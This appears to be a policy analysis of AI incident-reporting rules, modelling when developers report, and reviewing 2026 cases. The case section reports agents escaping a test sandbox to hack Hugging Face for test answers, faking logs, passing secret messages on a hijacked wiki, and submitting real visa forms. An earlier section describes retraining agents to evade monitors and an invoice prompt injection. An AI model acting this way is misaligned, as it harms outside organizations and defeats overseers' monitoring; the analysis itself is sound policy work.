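The guidance defines a near miss by how close an incident came to a loss of control, whereas the AI Incident Reporting Act covers near misses in which only luck prevented harm. The failed login is a near miss under the guidance even if the account contained nothing worth stealing. The guidance's definition is more useful to a developer that wants to improve its safeguards, because the developer doesn't have to imagine what an outsider might have suffered.

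A company deciding whether an event was a near miss has to judge what was reasonably foreseeable, which brings back some of the uncertainty of the forecasts in the previous section. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in their systems. If so, almost every blocked attempt makes a later, successful one foreseeable, and a busy company could have hundreds of near misses a month. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the guidance quotes for comparison, is stricter because it covers threats only if they are imminent. In the failed login example, an imminence test would at least distinguish an agent that gave up after one attempt from one that was working through a list of passwords when an engineer stopped it.

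### Actions that an attacker caused

A hostile instruction can make an agent do the same things it might do by mistake. In a prompt injection, for example, a criminal might hide text in an invoice telling the agent to replace suppliers' bank details, causing 300 suppliers to lose their next payment. The guidance excludes such actions because the attacker "instructed" them. It also excludes actions caused by a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody has deliberately built into a model and that a secret signal sets off.

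There is good reason to separate prompt injections from actions that nobody instructed. Hoefer notes that the two can produce similar headlines, although only in an injection was somebody trying to make the system misbehave. After an injection, the company needs to filter what its agent reads and warn others about the attacker, whereas after an uninstructed action it may have to retrain the model or restrict its access. Anyone who can send an agent a document can attempt an injection, so counting every one could also make it harder to notice the rarer cases in which an agent broke its limits unprompted.

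The distinction makes no difference to the 300 suppliers, however. The TechRadar article calls the exclusion a blind spot for the organizations that suffer the damage. Ordinary cybersecurity rules may fill part of the gap, because changing bank details without authority compromises the integrity of information. But whether anyone must report the attack, and to whom, will depend on rules written for hacked computers. The guidance also leaves out an operator who deliberately uses an agent for fraud, since that agent is doing what its operator told it to do.

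The exclusion is also difficult to apply quickly. On the first day, the company sees only that its agent changed 300 bank accounts. Searching the thousands of documents the agent had read may take weeks, and failing to find a hostile instruction doesn't prove there was none. Some cases are mixed. If the attacker used hidden text to request a change to one supplier's details and the agent went on to change 299 others, the attacker instructed the first change and arguably none of the rest.

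Other federal work may cover what the definition leaves out. Hoefer reports that the Super Intelligence Force is looking at a broader range of incidents that includes hacks and jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its restrictions. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 on attacks against AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction, and published its findings on 2 November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part revision of its main incident-response guide. The first part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The hidden line in the invoice would belong in the first part, and the operator's fraud in the second if NIST writes it.

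## Why uncertain triggers lead to too many or too few reports

A developer that can't tell whether an event is reportable must still decide by the deadline whether to report it. The consequences of each choice differ between companies, so the same vague wording can lead to many reports from one developer and none from another.

### When a company decides to report

Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that the authority would call the event reportable. If the company stays silent, the authority finds out with probability d and charges a penalty F if the event was in fact reportable. Reporting costs the company C, which includes staff time, damage to its reputation and any lawsuits that the report helps to start. Silence therefore has an expected cost of p × d × F, and a company that cares only about money reports when

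p × d × F > C, or equivalently p > C / (d × F).

If d = 0.3 and F = $1 million, the most California can charge for one violation, then failing to report an event that was certainly reportable costs the company $300,000 on average. If a report costs $50,000, the company reports once p passes 17 per cent. At $600,000 per report, the company never reports, even when it knows the law requires it to.

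The table adds a middle case and a penalty of $60 million, roughly what the AI Incident Reporting Act could impose for a month of failing to report.

| Cost of reporting | Company reports if p exceeds, with a $1 million penalty | Company reports if p exceeds, with a $60 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 17% | 0.3% |
| $250,000 | 83% | 1.4% |
| $600,000 | Never reports | 3.3% |

Vagueness affects reporting because it moves p away from 0 and 1. If 30 of 100 events are reportable, everyone knows which 30 under a bright-line rule. With a $1 million penalty, the companies in the first two rows would report exactly those. Under a vague standard, each event might look 30 per cent likely to be reportable. The company in the first row would then report all 100, including 70 that the authority didn't want, and the company in the second row would report none, even though neither is unusually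 nervous or bold. The company in the third row reports nothing under either kind of rule, so clearer wording wouldn't change its behaviour.

Silence can cost a company more in lost business than in legal penalties. If customers would punish a cover-up, the company loses money when the event comes out, whether or not the law required a report. Suppose that loss would be $3 million. With d = 0.3, it adds $900,000 to the expected cost of silence, and even the company in the third row would disclose every event. But it might prefer to tell its customers rather than the authority.

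A company also can't pay a penalty larger than what it has. For a start-up with $200,000 left, the expected penalty is therefore $60,000 instead of $300,000. If reporting costs $50,000, the start-up reports only once p reaches 83 per cent, whereas a rich company with the same reporting cost reports at 17 per cent.

### Why errors in both directions don't cancel

A vague standard can lead companies to behave wrongly even when they guess its meaning correctly on average. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) explains why. That working paper preceded *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986), the classic economic treatment of the problem.

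In their model, a company decides how far to take an activity that benefits it and harms others, without knowing where a court will draw the line. L is the total harm, and L′ is the extra harm from going slightly further. At the best level for society, L′ equals the company's own gain from going slightly further. G is the chance that a court finds the company's conduct unlawful, and G′ is the amount by which that chance rises if the company goes slightly further. If a company that loses in court must pay for all the harm, then going slightly beyond the best level changes its expected profit by

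(1 − G) × L′ − G′ × L.

In one of Calfee and Craswell's examples, a railway decides how much to spend on stopping sparks from setting fire to nearby fields. Spending a little less saves money, and the court may excuse the railway for the extra fires. The first term measures that advantage. But spending less also makes the court more likely to find the railway careless and charge it for every fire, including those that would have happened anyway. The second term measures that risk. The railway takes too little care if the first term is larger and too much if the second is. Calfee and Craswell show that the two terms need not balance even when the court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. Companies that dislike risk are more cautious.

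The effect of uncertainty also depends on how the penalty is calculated. If the court charges companies only for the harm above the permitted level, a slight violation costs them almost nothing. They then have no incentive to be overly cautious, so uncertainty can only make them too lax.

Reporting laws usually impose a fine, and Calfee and Craswell also have a formula for that case. Suppose a company reports only events in which suppliers lose more than $100,000, and that this is the best cut-off for society. Raising the cut-off by $1,000 would save the company $2,000 a year in reporting costs. If its cut-off is higher than the authority's, it expects to pay $300,000 a year in fines.

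Making a reporting rule vaguer can turn over-reporting into under-reporting. If the company thinks the authority's cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from $50,000 to $150,000, raising its own cut-off by $1,000 adds one percentage point to the chance of a violation. The expected cost is $3,000, which is more than the saving, so the company is better off lowering its cut-off and reporting too much. If the range is instead zero to $200,000, the midpoint is still $100,000, but the same change adds only half a percentage point, or $1,500. That is less than the saving, so the company raises its cut-off and reports too little.

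An expected penalty of $200,000 would correct the company's incentive in the first case, and $400,000 would in the second. A legislature therefore can't choose the right fine without knowing how uncertain companies are about the rule. It could instead move the official cut-off to offset the error, but it would still need to know whether companies were reporting too much or too little.

*Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, uses different assumptions and reaches more definite conclusions. It finds that companies tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower. It also argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. Under a reporting duty, this could happen as lawyers learned which failures to report the authority had let pass. A regulator can respond by clarifying the law or, less obviously, by reminding everyone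 that it is still ambiguous.

Ambiguity can also harm companies. According to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), more uncertainty harms firms when the authority is more likely to pursue larger violations. Developers who expect such enforcement have a selfish reason to ask for a clearer trigger.

### Who pays to work out what the law means

Somebody has to decide whether an agent's mistake was "significant" or a risk "material". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between a rule and a standard as a choice about when to do that work. Rules usually take more work to write, because most of their content is settled before anyone acts. Standards take more work to use, because each company has to predict what they mean and an official or judge has to settle the meaning afterwards.

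On cost alone, detailed rules are a better choice than standards for frequent small events, but not for rare large ones. Suppose a detailed rule costs $2 million to write and a standard costs $200,000. The company and the authority together spend $500 classifying each event under the rule, compared with $10,000 under the standard. The rule becomes cheaper after about 190 events. The invoice agent from earlier sections, which exceeded its permissions 200 times a month, would reach that number within a month. Incidents on the scale of California's catastrophic-risk limits might never reach it, and officials who tried to write detailed rules for them would have no past cases to learn from.

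Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out how it applies to them. A company with 200 events a month won't pay a lawyer to examine each one. Under a standard, it will adopt its own rough rule, such as "report if a supplier complains", and the authority may not know what that rule is.

A rule can be simple or complicated, as long as its content is set in advance. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a simple rule, while a table of 300 kinds of agent behaviour, each marked as reportable or not, would be a complicated one. The table would lead to fewer unnecessary reports and fewer missed ones, but it would take companies more work to read and officials more work to keep current. When people complain that precise triggers miss important events, the problem is often that the triggers are too simple, which more detail could partly fix.

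### Making a report cheaper than silence

Clear wording doesn't help if a company knows an event is reportable but still prefers not to report it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) consider people who have caused harm and can either confess and pay a guaranteed sanction or stay silent and risk a larger one. They confess only if the guaranteed sanction is no greater than the larger one multiplied by the chance of being caught. With a 30 per cent chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, the sanction for confessing can be at most $300,000.

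If the state sets the cost of confessing at $300,000, people have the same incentive to avoid causing harm as before, since they expect to lose $300,000 either way. But the state no longer has to investigate those who confess, and they face a known cost instead of an uncertain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that self-reporting can improve on the best scheme without it, at least when reports are cheap to process.

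If reports are expensive to process, the saving can disappear. Suppose officials spend $50,000 to examine a company and examine 30 per cent of companies. Each confession then saves them an average of $15,000 in examination costs. But they must also process reports from the 70 per cent of confessing companies they would never have examined. On these figures, confessions save the authority money only if each costs less than about $21,000 to process. This calculation ignores the value of an early warning, which Kaplow and Shavell mention only in passing, with a toxic spill as their example. For AI incidents, that value may be the main reason to want the report.

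Their model also assumes that the state controls how much a violator loses by confessing. A legislature has much less control over what an AI developer loses by reporting an incident, because customers, journalists and plaintiffs impose most of that loss. It can restrict the use of reports in court, as the AI Incident Reporting Act would, but it can't stop customers from leaving. If reporting still costs the developer $600,000 after such protections, the state can raise the expected cost of not reporting only by increasing the penalty or improving detection.

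The chance of detection also changes over time. Before any supplier notices a problem, the company may think the authority has only a 10 per cent chance of finding out. The expected cost of silence is then at most $100,000, so a company with a reporting cost of $600,000 does not report. After a supplier complains, the chance may rise to 80 per cent, and the company reports if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the event is reportable. The authority therefore learns of the event only after others know about it, when a warning is less useful. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a larger reward for confessing when the authorities have little evidence, which would encourage earlier reports.

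They also explain why some people don't report even when the law seems to make it worthwhile. Some underestimate the penalty or the chance of detection, and others know they are unlikely to be caught. Still others don't know they have anything to report, such as a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. An AI developer can deliberately avoid learning that it has something to report.

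### Not looking and hiding

California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that discovers nothing has nothing to report. Suppose a company spends $20,000 a month reviewing its agent's logs, and each month's review has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a reportable event. If reporting costs $50,000, the duty to report adds an average of $5,000 to the cost of each review. If reporting costs $600,000 and the expected penalty for silence is $300,000, the company would rather risk the penalty, and the duty adds an average of $30,000, which is more than the review itself costs.

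The company has its own reason to review the deployment, since a review might prevent $28,000 worth of damage a month to the company and its customers. Without a reporting duty, the company would pay $20,000 for the review. With the duty and the higher reporting cost, the review effectively costs $50,000, so the company stops reviewing. Although the law was meant to inform the authority, it leaves even the company knowing less.

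Penalizing companies for unreported events whether or not they knew about them would remove this advantage. If the authority found and penalized 30 per cent of such events, a company that never looked would expect to pay $30,000 a month. A company with the lower reporting cost would prefer to spend $20,000 on the review and an average of $5,000 on reports. A company with the higher reporting cost would also go back to reviewing its logs, because the expected penalty is the same either way and the review prevents more damage than it costs, but it wouldn't report what it found. The "reasonable belief" tests in New York and Illinois fall between the two approaches, since they apply to facts a company already has but don't require it to look for more.

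A company that does look can also respond to the cost of reporting by making the reportable behaviour harder to see. If each report costs $50,000 and its agent breaks its limits ten times a month, the company pays $500,000 a month. It might spend several million dollars to find out why the agent breaks its limits, or it might cheaply retrain the agent to avoid whatever its monitoring system flags. This retraining rewards the agent equally for obeying its limits and for breaking them in ways the monitor misses.

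Outsiders might not be able to tell whether the company fixed the cause of the violations or its retraining mostly taught the agent to avoid the monitor. In the first case, the true number of violations could fall from ten to two, and the monitor would record two. In the second, the true number might be eight, but the monitor would also record two because it caught only a quarter of them. Officials would see reports fall by 80 per cent in both cases, but the second company would be more dangerous than before because it could no longer detect most of the remaining violations.

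The company could get the same result without retraining anything, by narrowing what the monitor records or by having the agent do risky work in an environment the company labels a test. These responses become more tempting as the consequences of each report get worse for the company, regardless of who imposes them. Officials add to the temptation when they treat a high number of reports as proof of a bad developer. They may also be mistaken, because the developer with the best monitor may well file the most reports. A later section discusses one remedy, safe harbours, which protect companies that report.

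### What the authority can do with the reports

The authority has to find the serious events among those that companies report. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 events in a year are serious. A loose trigger that causes companies to report 90 per cent of the serious events and 20 per cent of the others produces 207 reports, of which 9 are serious and 198 are false alarms. A strict trigger that causes them to report half of the serious events and 2 per cent of the others produces about 25 reports, 5 of them serious.

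If the authority has enough staff to study 25 reports and picks them at random, it will study about one serious case under the loose trigger, compared with all five that companies reported under the strict trigger. This happens even though companies reported almost twice as many serious cases under the loose trigger.

| | Loose trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events reported, out of 10 | 9 | 5 |
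| Other events reported, out of 990 | 198 | About 20 |
| Share of reports that are serious | 4% | 20% |
| Serious cases found by studying 25 reports at random | About 1 | 5 |
| Serious cases found by studying 25 reports after sorting | About 7 | 5 |

The loose trigger is right about most events, but serious events are so rare that false alarms still outnumber serious reports. If it wrongly flags 20 per cent of 990 harmless events and correctly flags 90 per cent of 10 serious ones, it produces 198 false alarms and 9 serious reports. Statisticians call neglect of this effect the base-rate fallacy.

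The last row shows what happens if officials first read each report quickly and put those that look serious on a priority pile. If this step picks out 80 per cent of the serious reports and 10 per cent of the others, the loose trigger's 207 reports shrink to a pile of 27, about 7 of which are serious. If officials then study 25 of the 27, they find nearly all 7, which is more than the strict trigger could deliver.

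Sorting doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. The loose trigger does better once a serious report is about five and a half times as likely as a false alarm to reach the priority pile. In the example, it is eight times as likely. Reading all 207 reports at half an hour each would take about 100 hours, far less time than 25 full investigations.

However, the reports must contain information the authority can use to sort them. On California's form, companies give a short description of the event and the reason it qualifies. That may be enough to distinguish an injury from a technical violation, but not a harmless deception from an alarming one. Companies could rate severity themselves, but each would use its own scale, and some would understate severity to avoid attention. Others might mark everything urgent for fear of blame, and the authority would again have to pick reports at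 random.

More staff would also help. Even without sorting, the authority would find more serious cases with the loose trigger than with the strict one if it could study more than 115 reports a year. Reports that nobody studies can still be useful. If a new kind of failure becomes known in November, officials can search the year's reports for earlier examples, including those that the strict trigger would have left out.

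### When a report is worth requiring

An authority should require a report when the expected benefit of receiving it exceeds the cost of handling it. If q is the chance that an event is serious, B the benefit of early notice when it is, and H the handling cost, the rule is to require a report when

q × B > H, or q > H / B.

The developer's p is an estimate of how officials would interpret the law, while the authority's q concerns what has happened or might happen to outsiders. A company can therefore be certain that officials would want to hear about an event that is very unlikely to harm outsiders.

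B is the part of the harm that notice could prevent, not the whole harm. If handling a report costs $20,000 and early notice would save a few suppliers $100,000, the authority should want a report only when the chance of serious trouble exceeds 20 per cent. If notice could save $2 million, the cut-off falls to 1 per cent. In a $5 billion disaster, notice that prevented one-hundredth of the loss would save $50 million, and the cut-off would be 0.04 per cent. Very large harms therefore justify emergency reports at very low probabilities, but only if somebody can act on the warning in time.

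By this reasoning, a trigger that requires a catastrophe to be probable sets the threshold more than a thousand times too high, and the 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a $5 billion collapse in payment systems, from the earlier comparison of legal wordings, would be worth reporting.

The same reasoning, however, could justify reports about almost anything, because almost anyone who releases a capable agent can imagine a 0.04 per cent chance of disaster. The formula gives such low cut-offs because it counts only the cost of handling one more report and assumes that officials have time for it. When they are fully occupied, they can study a new report only by setting another aside. Under the strict trigger, a report has a 20 per cent chance of being serious. If finding a serious case is worth $2 million, the report set aside was worth $400,000 on average, so studying the new one really costs $420,000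 instead of $20,000. The cut-off then rises from 1 per cent to 21 per cent for events of the same kind, but only from 0.04 per cent to 0.8 per cent for a disaster where notice would save $50 million.

A developer has no reason to choose these cut-offs for itself. Its own cut-off depends on C, d and F, which don't measure the benefit to outsiders or officials' time. With a reporting cost of $50,000 and a $1 million penalty, it reports whenever p exceeds 17 per cent, whether the event threatens ten invoices or the whole payment system. One way to bring its cut-off closer to these is to state the probability in the trigger, so that a 1 per cent chance of disaster is clearly reportable and p is close to 1. The developer would still need a credible way to estimate that 1 per cent.

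### How high fines dilute reports

A legislature that raises the fine for failing to report can leave an authority with more reports but less information. Takáts (2011) shows how this happens with money laundering in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and the government can fine a bank for failing to report one that turns out to be criminal, but it doesn't fine banks for reporting innocent customers.

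In the fuller version of the model (Takáts 2006), the bank first decides whether to pay to examine a transaction. If it does, it gets an indication, sometimes wrong, of whether the money is criminal. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. Officials see whether the bank filed a report, but not how suspicious the bank was, and decide on that basis how hard to investigate. If they prove a crime that the bank didn't report, the bank pays the fine even if it never examined the transaction, whereas under a discovery rule its ignorance would protect it.

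The fine has to be high enough to make examination worthwhile, but not so high that the bank also reports transactions it believes are innocent. Put the developer of the invoice agent in the bank's place, with these assumptions:

- one in ten unusual events is serious
- examining an event costs $1,000 and gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time
- filing a report costs $1,000
- officials establish the truth about 82 per cent of reported events and 2 per cent of unreported ones

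An event that looks bad after examination has a 50 per cent chance of being serious, compared with about 1.2 per cent for one that looks harmless. In Takáts's formulas, a fine between about $656,000 and $4.1 million makes the developer examine every event and report only those that look bad. Officials then establish the truth about 74 per cent of the serious events. With a fine above $4.1 million, the developer reports everything, because even a 1.2 per cent chance of being wrong is too expensive. Officials can no longer tell which events looked bad. If they spread the same number of successful investigations over all the reported events, they establish the truth about only 16 per cent of the serious ones.

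If the fine for failing to report is very high, the developer pays to examine and report every event, and nobody learns anything from the reports. Society is then worse off than it would be with no fine. If the fine is very low, the developer examines nothing and accepts the occasional penalty. Takáts concludes that a government unsure of the right level should prefer to set the fine too low rather than too high.

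He also argues that the fine should be lower for more serious harms. Officials investigate serious crimes harder, which already makes failing to report riskier for the bank. Raising the fine as well could push the bank into reporting everything. In the decision model at the start of this section, d is higher for these crimes, so F can be lower without changing the company's choice.

Takáts finds that lowering the cost of filing can make selective reporting impossible. Suppose an online form cuts that cost from $1,000 to $100. The developer then reports harmless-looking events once the fine exceeds $410,000, but it doesn't examine events unless the fine is at least $566,000. Any fine high enough to make it examine events therefore also makes it report the harmless-looking ones. A filing fee of about $40 would make selective reporting possible again, though only within a narrow range of fines.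 He recommends such fees because each extra report makes the others less informative, a harm that the sender doesn't otherwise bear. For AI incidents, a fee would also discourage a company that already finds reporting too expensive, which could worsen under-reporting.

The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts points to American figures in which reports multiplied while prosecutions fell after 1999. But in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that inspections of Italian banks increased reporting, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

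Some of Takáts's assumptions fit AI developers poorly. In his model, officials learn nothing from a report except that the bank filed it. A developer can also describe what its agent did, which systems it reached and how confident the engineers are. Officials can use these details to sort the reports, which can make a loose trigger workable. Takáts also assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew, but a developer's logs can show whether engineers thought an event was harmless, if the law makes the company keep them. An authority could then penalize the company both for filing reports it knew were pointless and for not reporting events it knew were serious.

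The assumption about penalties fits AI reporting laws better, because they punish missed reports much more readily than unnecessary ones, though California also prohibits materially false statements. Dilution is most likely where a heavy penalty applies to frequent and ambiguous events. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to this, because it covers near misses and could impose a penalty of $2 million for each day a company fails to report. Its protections for companies that report would also lower C, which would encourage both useful and unnecessary reports.

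Over-reporting by some companies can also lead others to under-report. Officials busy with false alarms have less time to look for unreported events, so d falls. If it fell from 0.3 to 0.1, a $1 million penalty would amount to only $100,000 on average, and a company with a $250,000 reporting cost, which used to report the clearest cases, would stop reporting altogether. The cautious company would still report at any probability above 50 per cent, so the authority would keep receiving that company's doubtful cases while losing the other's certain ones.

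## What AI developers reported and did not report in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into another company's systems, took over an abandoned website, submitted American visa applications and sent a false tip to the police. Most of these incidents became public weeks or months later, some only because outsiders had noticed them. Some delays occurred because no reporting trigger applied, and others because the developer hadn't noticed what its agent had done. In at least one case, the developer knew and chose not to disclose it.

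### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident began in ExploitGym, a test of how well agents find and exploit software flaws. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents used such a flaw between June and July to reach the internet without authorization. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's solutions. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test.

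Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in it on 21 July, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Most items on California's list of critical safety incidents clearly didn't apply, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far less than $1 billion.

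The item on deception is harder to rule out. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. If the exclusion didn't apply, the duty to report depended on whether the faked logs showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". About 700 agents had joined an attack on an outside company, which is at least some evidence of that risk. In the remark reported, Snow did not explain why the state thought otherwise.

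A spokesperson for his office said that SB 53 wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. That would be a good reason to exclude an ordinary break-in at OpenAI's offices, but it is a less convincing reason to exclude an attack that OpenAI's own models carried out.

In Europe, harm was less of an obstacle, because the Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches. It was less clear whether the law applied to the models at all. The AI Act's reporting duty begins once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. But two models took part, and only one was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The duty may therefore have applied because of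 the released model.

GovAI says OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but doesn't give the date or legal basis of the notice. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July, so if the Code's five-day deadline applied, it was 26 July at the latest. Without the date of the notice, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to tell either authority that its agents had attacked another company.

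A control-based trigger would have applied whether or not the models were on the market or anyone was hurt. It could also have applied earlier, when OpenAI learned that agents had escaped the test environment, though it is unclear exactly when that was. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, but the outside investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack.

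State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have called for strengthening SB 53.

### The hijacked German wiki

OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. They used it for two months to pass messages to one another and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web. Outside researchers reconstructed the episode, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

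OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The first reason is defensible if a security incident requires a breach of confidential data or a damaged system, since nobody stole anything or was known to have suffered measurable harm. But the agents had spent two months on somebody else's website doing something nobody had asked for, which would almost certainly be a control incident under the federal guidance published that October.

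OpenAI's second reason could be a bigger problem for a regulator. If a developer reports only new kinds of behaviour, the authority may learn about every kind of failure without learning how often each one happens, because measuring frequency requires reports of repeat cases too.

A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had eventually filed an incident report with the Commission, but would not say when it arrived. The Next Web notes that it was unclear which obligation the report fell under. The episode was not clearly a serious cybersecurity breach or a serious harm. A report sent in September would have been months late if one of the Code's deadlines applied in the spring, and voluntary if none did.

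OpenAI may have filed the wiki report without being sure that it had to. The reporting model in the previous section would predict this where penalties are high. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent and reporting costs $600,000, the company should report once it thinks there is a 0.33 per cent chance that the event is reportable. With California's maximum penalty of $1 million, it would never report. However, the episode may already have been public when OpenAI filed, in which case the chance of detection was 100 per cent and OpenAI had little to gain by not reporting.

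### OpenAI's voluntary rules

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own criteria for disclosure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. An incident can qualify even if it caused no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, so in this respect the criteria are broader than California's. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and it reports them to the public rather than to an authority.

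Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident. Safety staff then establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and how much more work the case needs. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). Complex cases have no fixed timetable. OpenAI told reporters that the attack on Hugging Face would have been a complex case (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026).

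The framework therefore gives the company the most time to report the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about. This makes some sense for a public account, which should be accurate and shouldn't reveal an unrepaired weakness. It would be a poor rule for warning an authority or a victim, and the laws mostly shorten the deadline when the danger is greater. The framework allows for notifying third parties during a large investigation but doesn't appear to set a deadline.

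OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, from October 2025, a model couldn't find a source for its answer, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that. In another, from April 2026, agents that were supposed to work only with local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent put them on the public internet. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes both. OpenAI disclosed the first about eleven months later and the second about five months later. Neither seems to have harmed anyone, so a reporting trigger that requires harm would not have covered them. They are still useful warnings, because an agent that uploads a harmless workbook could also upload a customer's payroll.

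OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Anthropic's disclosures in October concerned stranger and less damaging behaviour.

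According to Hoefer, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It sent one visa application in May and 19 in August. Aydogan writes that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day that did not name the affected systems. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

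The notice came about five months after the May application and five to ten weeks after the August ones. No existing law required it. Nobody was injured, the damage was trivial, and Anthropic is not known to have found any deception. An effect-based trigger would have to be very sensitive to catch 20 incomplete forms. The episode matters because the model moved from a practice environment to a live government service without anyone telling it to, and it might have done the same with a form that had immediate consequences. A control-based trigger would have covered that unprompted move.

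A model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the company told the police in early October. The police criticized what they described as a delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Anthropic told the police within a week or two of detecting it, which would probably have met even a 15-day deadline.

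A broader trigger would therefore have made little difference to the tip. To tell the police much sooner, Anthropic would have had to check more quickly what its test models were sending to the outside world. The police also needed to know more urgently than any regulator, because they could have been spending time on a false lead.

The table compares the four cases. The column on control incidents applies the federal definition, which did not appear until mid-October.

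| Incident | When the agents acted | When the developer knew | Notice | Legal trigger | Control incident? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 21 July; irregular activity detected in May | EU authorities, date unknown | California: not met, according to officials. EU: unclear | Yes | IBTimes UK; Mission Local; GovAI |
| German wiki | Spring, for two months | Weeks before 5 September | European Commission, date unknown | California: apparently not met. EU: unclear | Yes | The Next Web |
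| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 8 October | State Department, 8 October | None apparent | Probably | Aydogan; Hoefer |
| False police tip | July | Late September | Philadelphia police, early October | None apparent | Probably | Hoefer |

### The White House's demand

Anthropic's disclosures prompted the Super Intelligence Force to demand on 9 October that developers report incidents immediately. The following week, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to Stan.

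The demand named no penalty and did not make clear what would start the time limit for reporting. There was also no system yet for receiving reports. On 15 October, the task force gave that job to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. The task force's charter, adopted the same day, gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

It was also unclear which incidents the demand covered. Aydogan says it covers "security incidents" involving a company's models, while Hoefer says it covers incidents in general. The difference matters because OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki on the ground that it wasn't a security incident. Anthropic could have made the same argument about the visa applications, since the State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems. If the demand covers only security incidents, it might not cover the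 episode that prompted it.

The broader reading could instead produce too many reports. Michael's system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. If users jailbreak a popular chatbot 1,000 times a day and the developer has to report each jailbreak, the government will receive 365,000 reports a year about one product. Officials would presumably limit the duty to serious jailbreaks, but they would then have to define "serious".

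### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about doing so. In the complaint, California says that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. Outside researchers have also found fewer incidents on their own than OpenAI disclosed to investigators, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has tested any of these claims.

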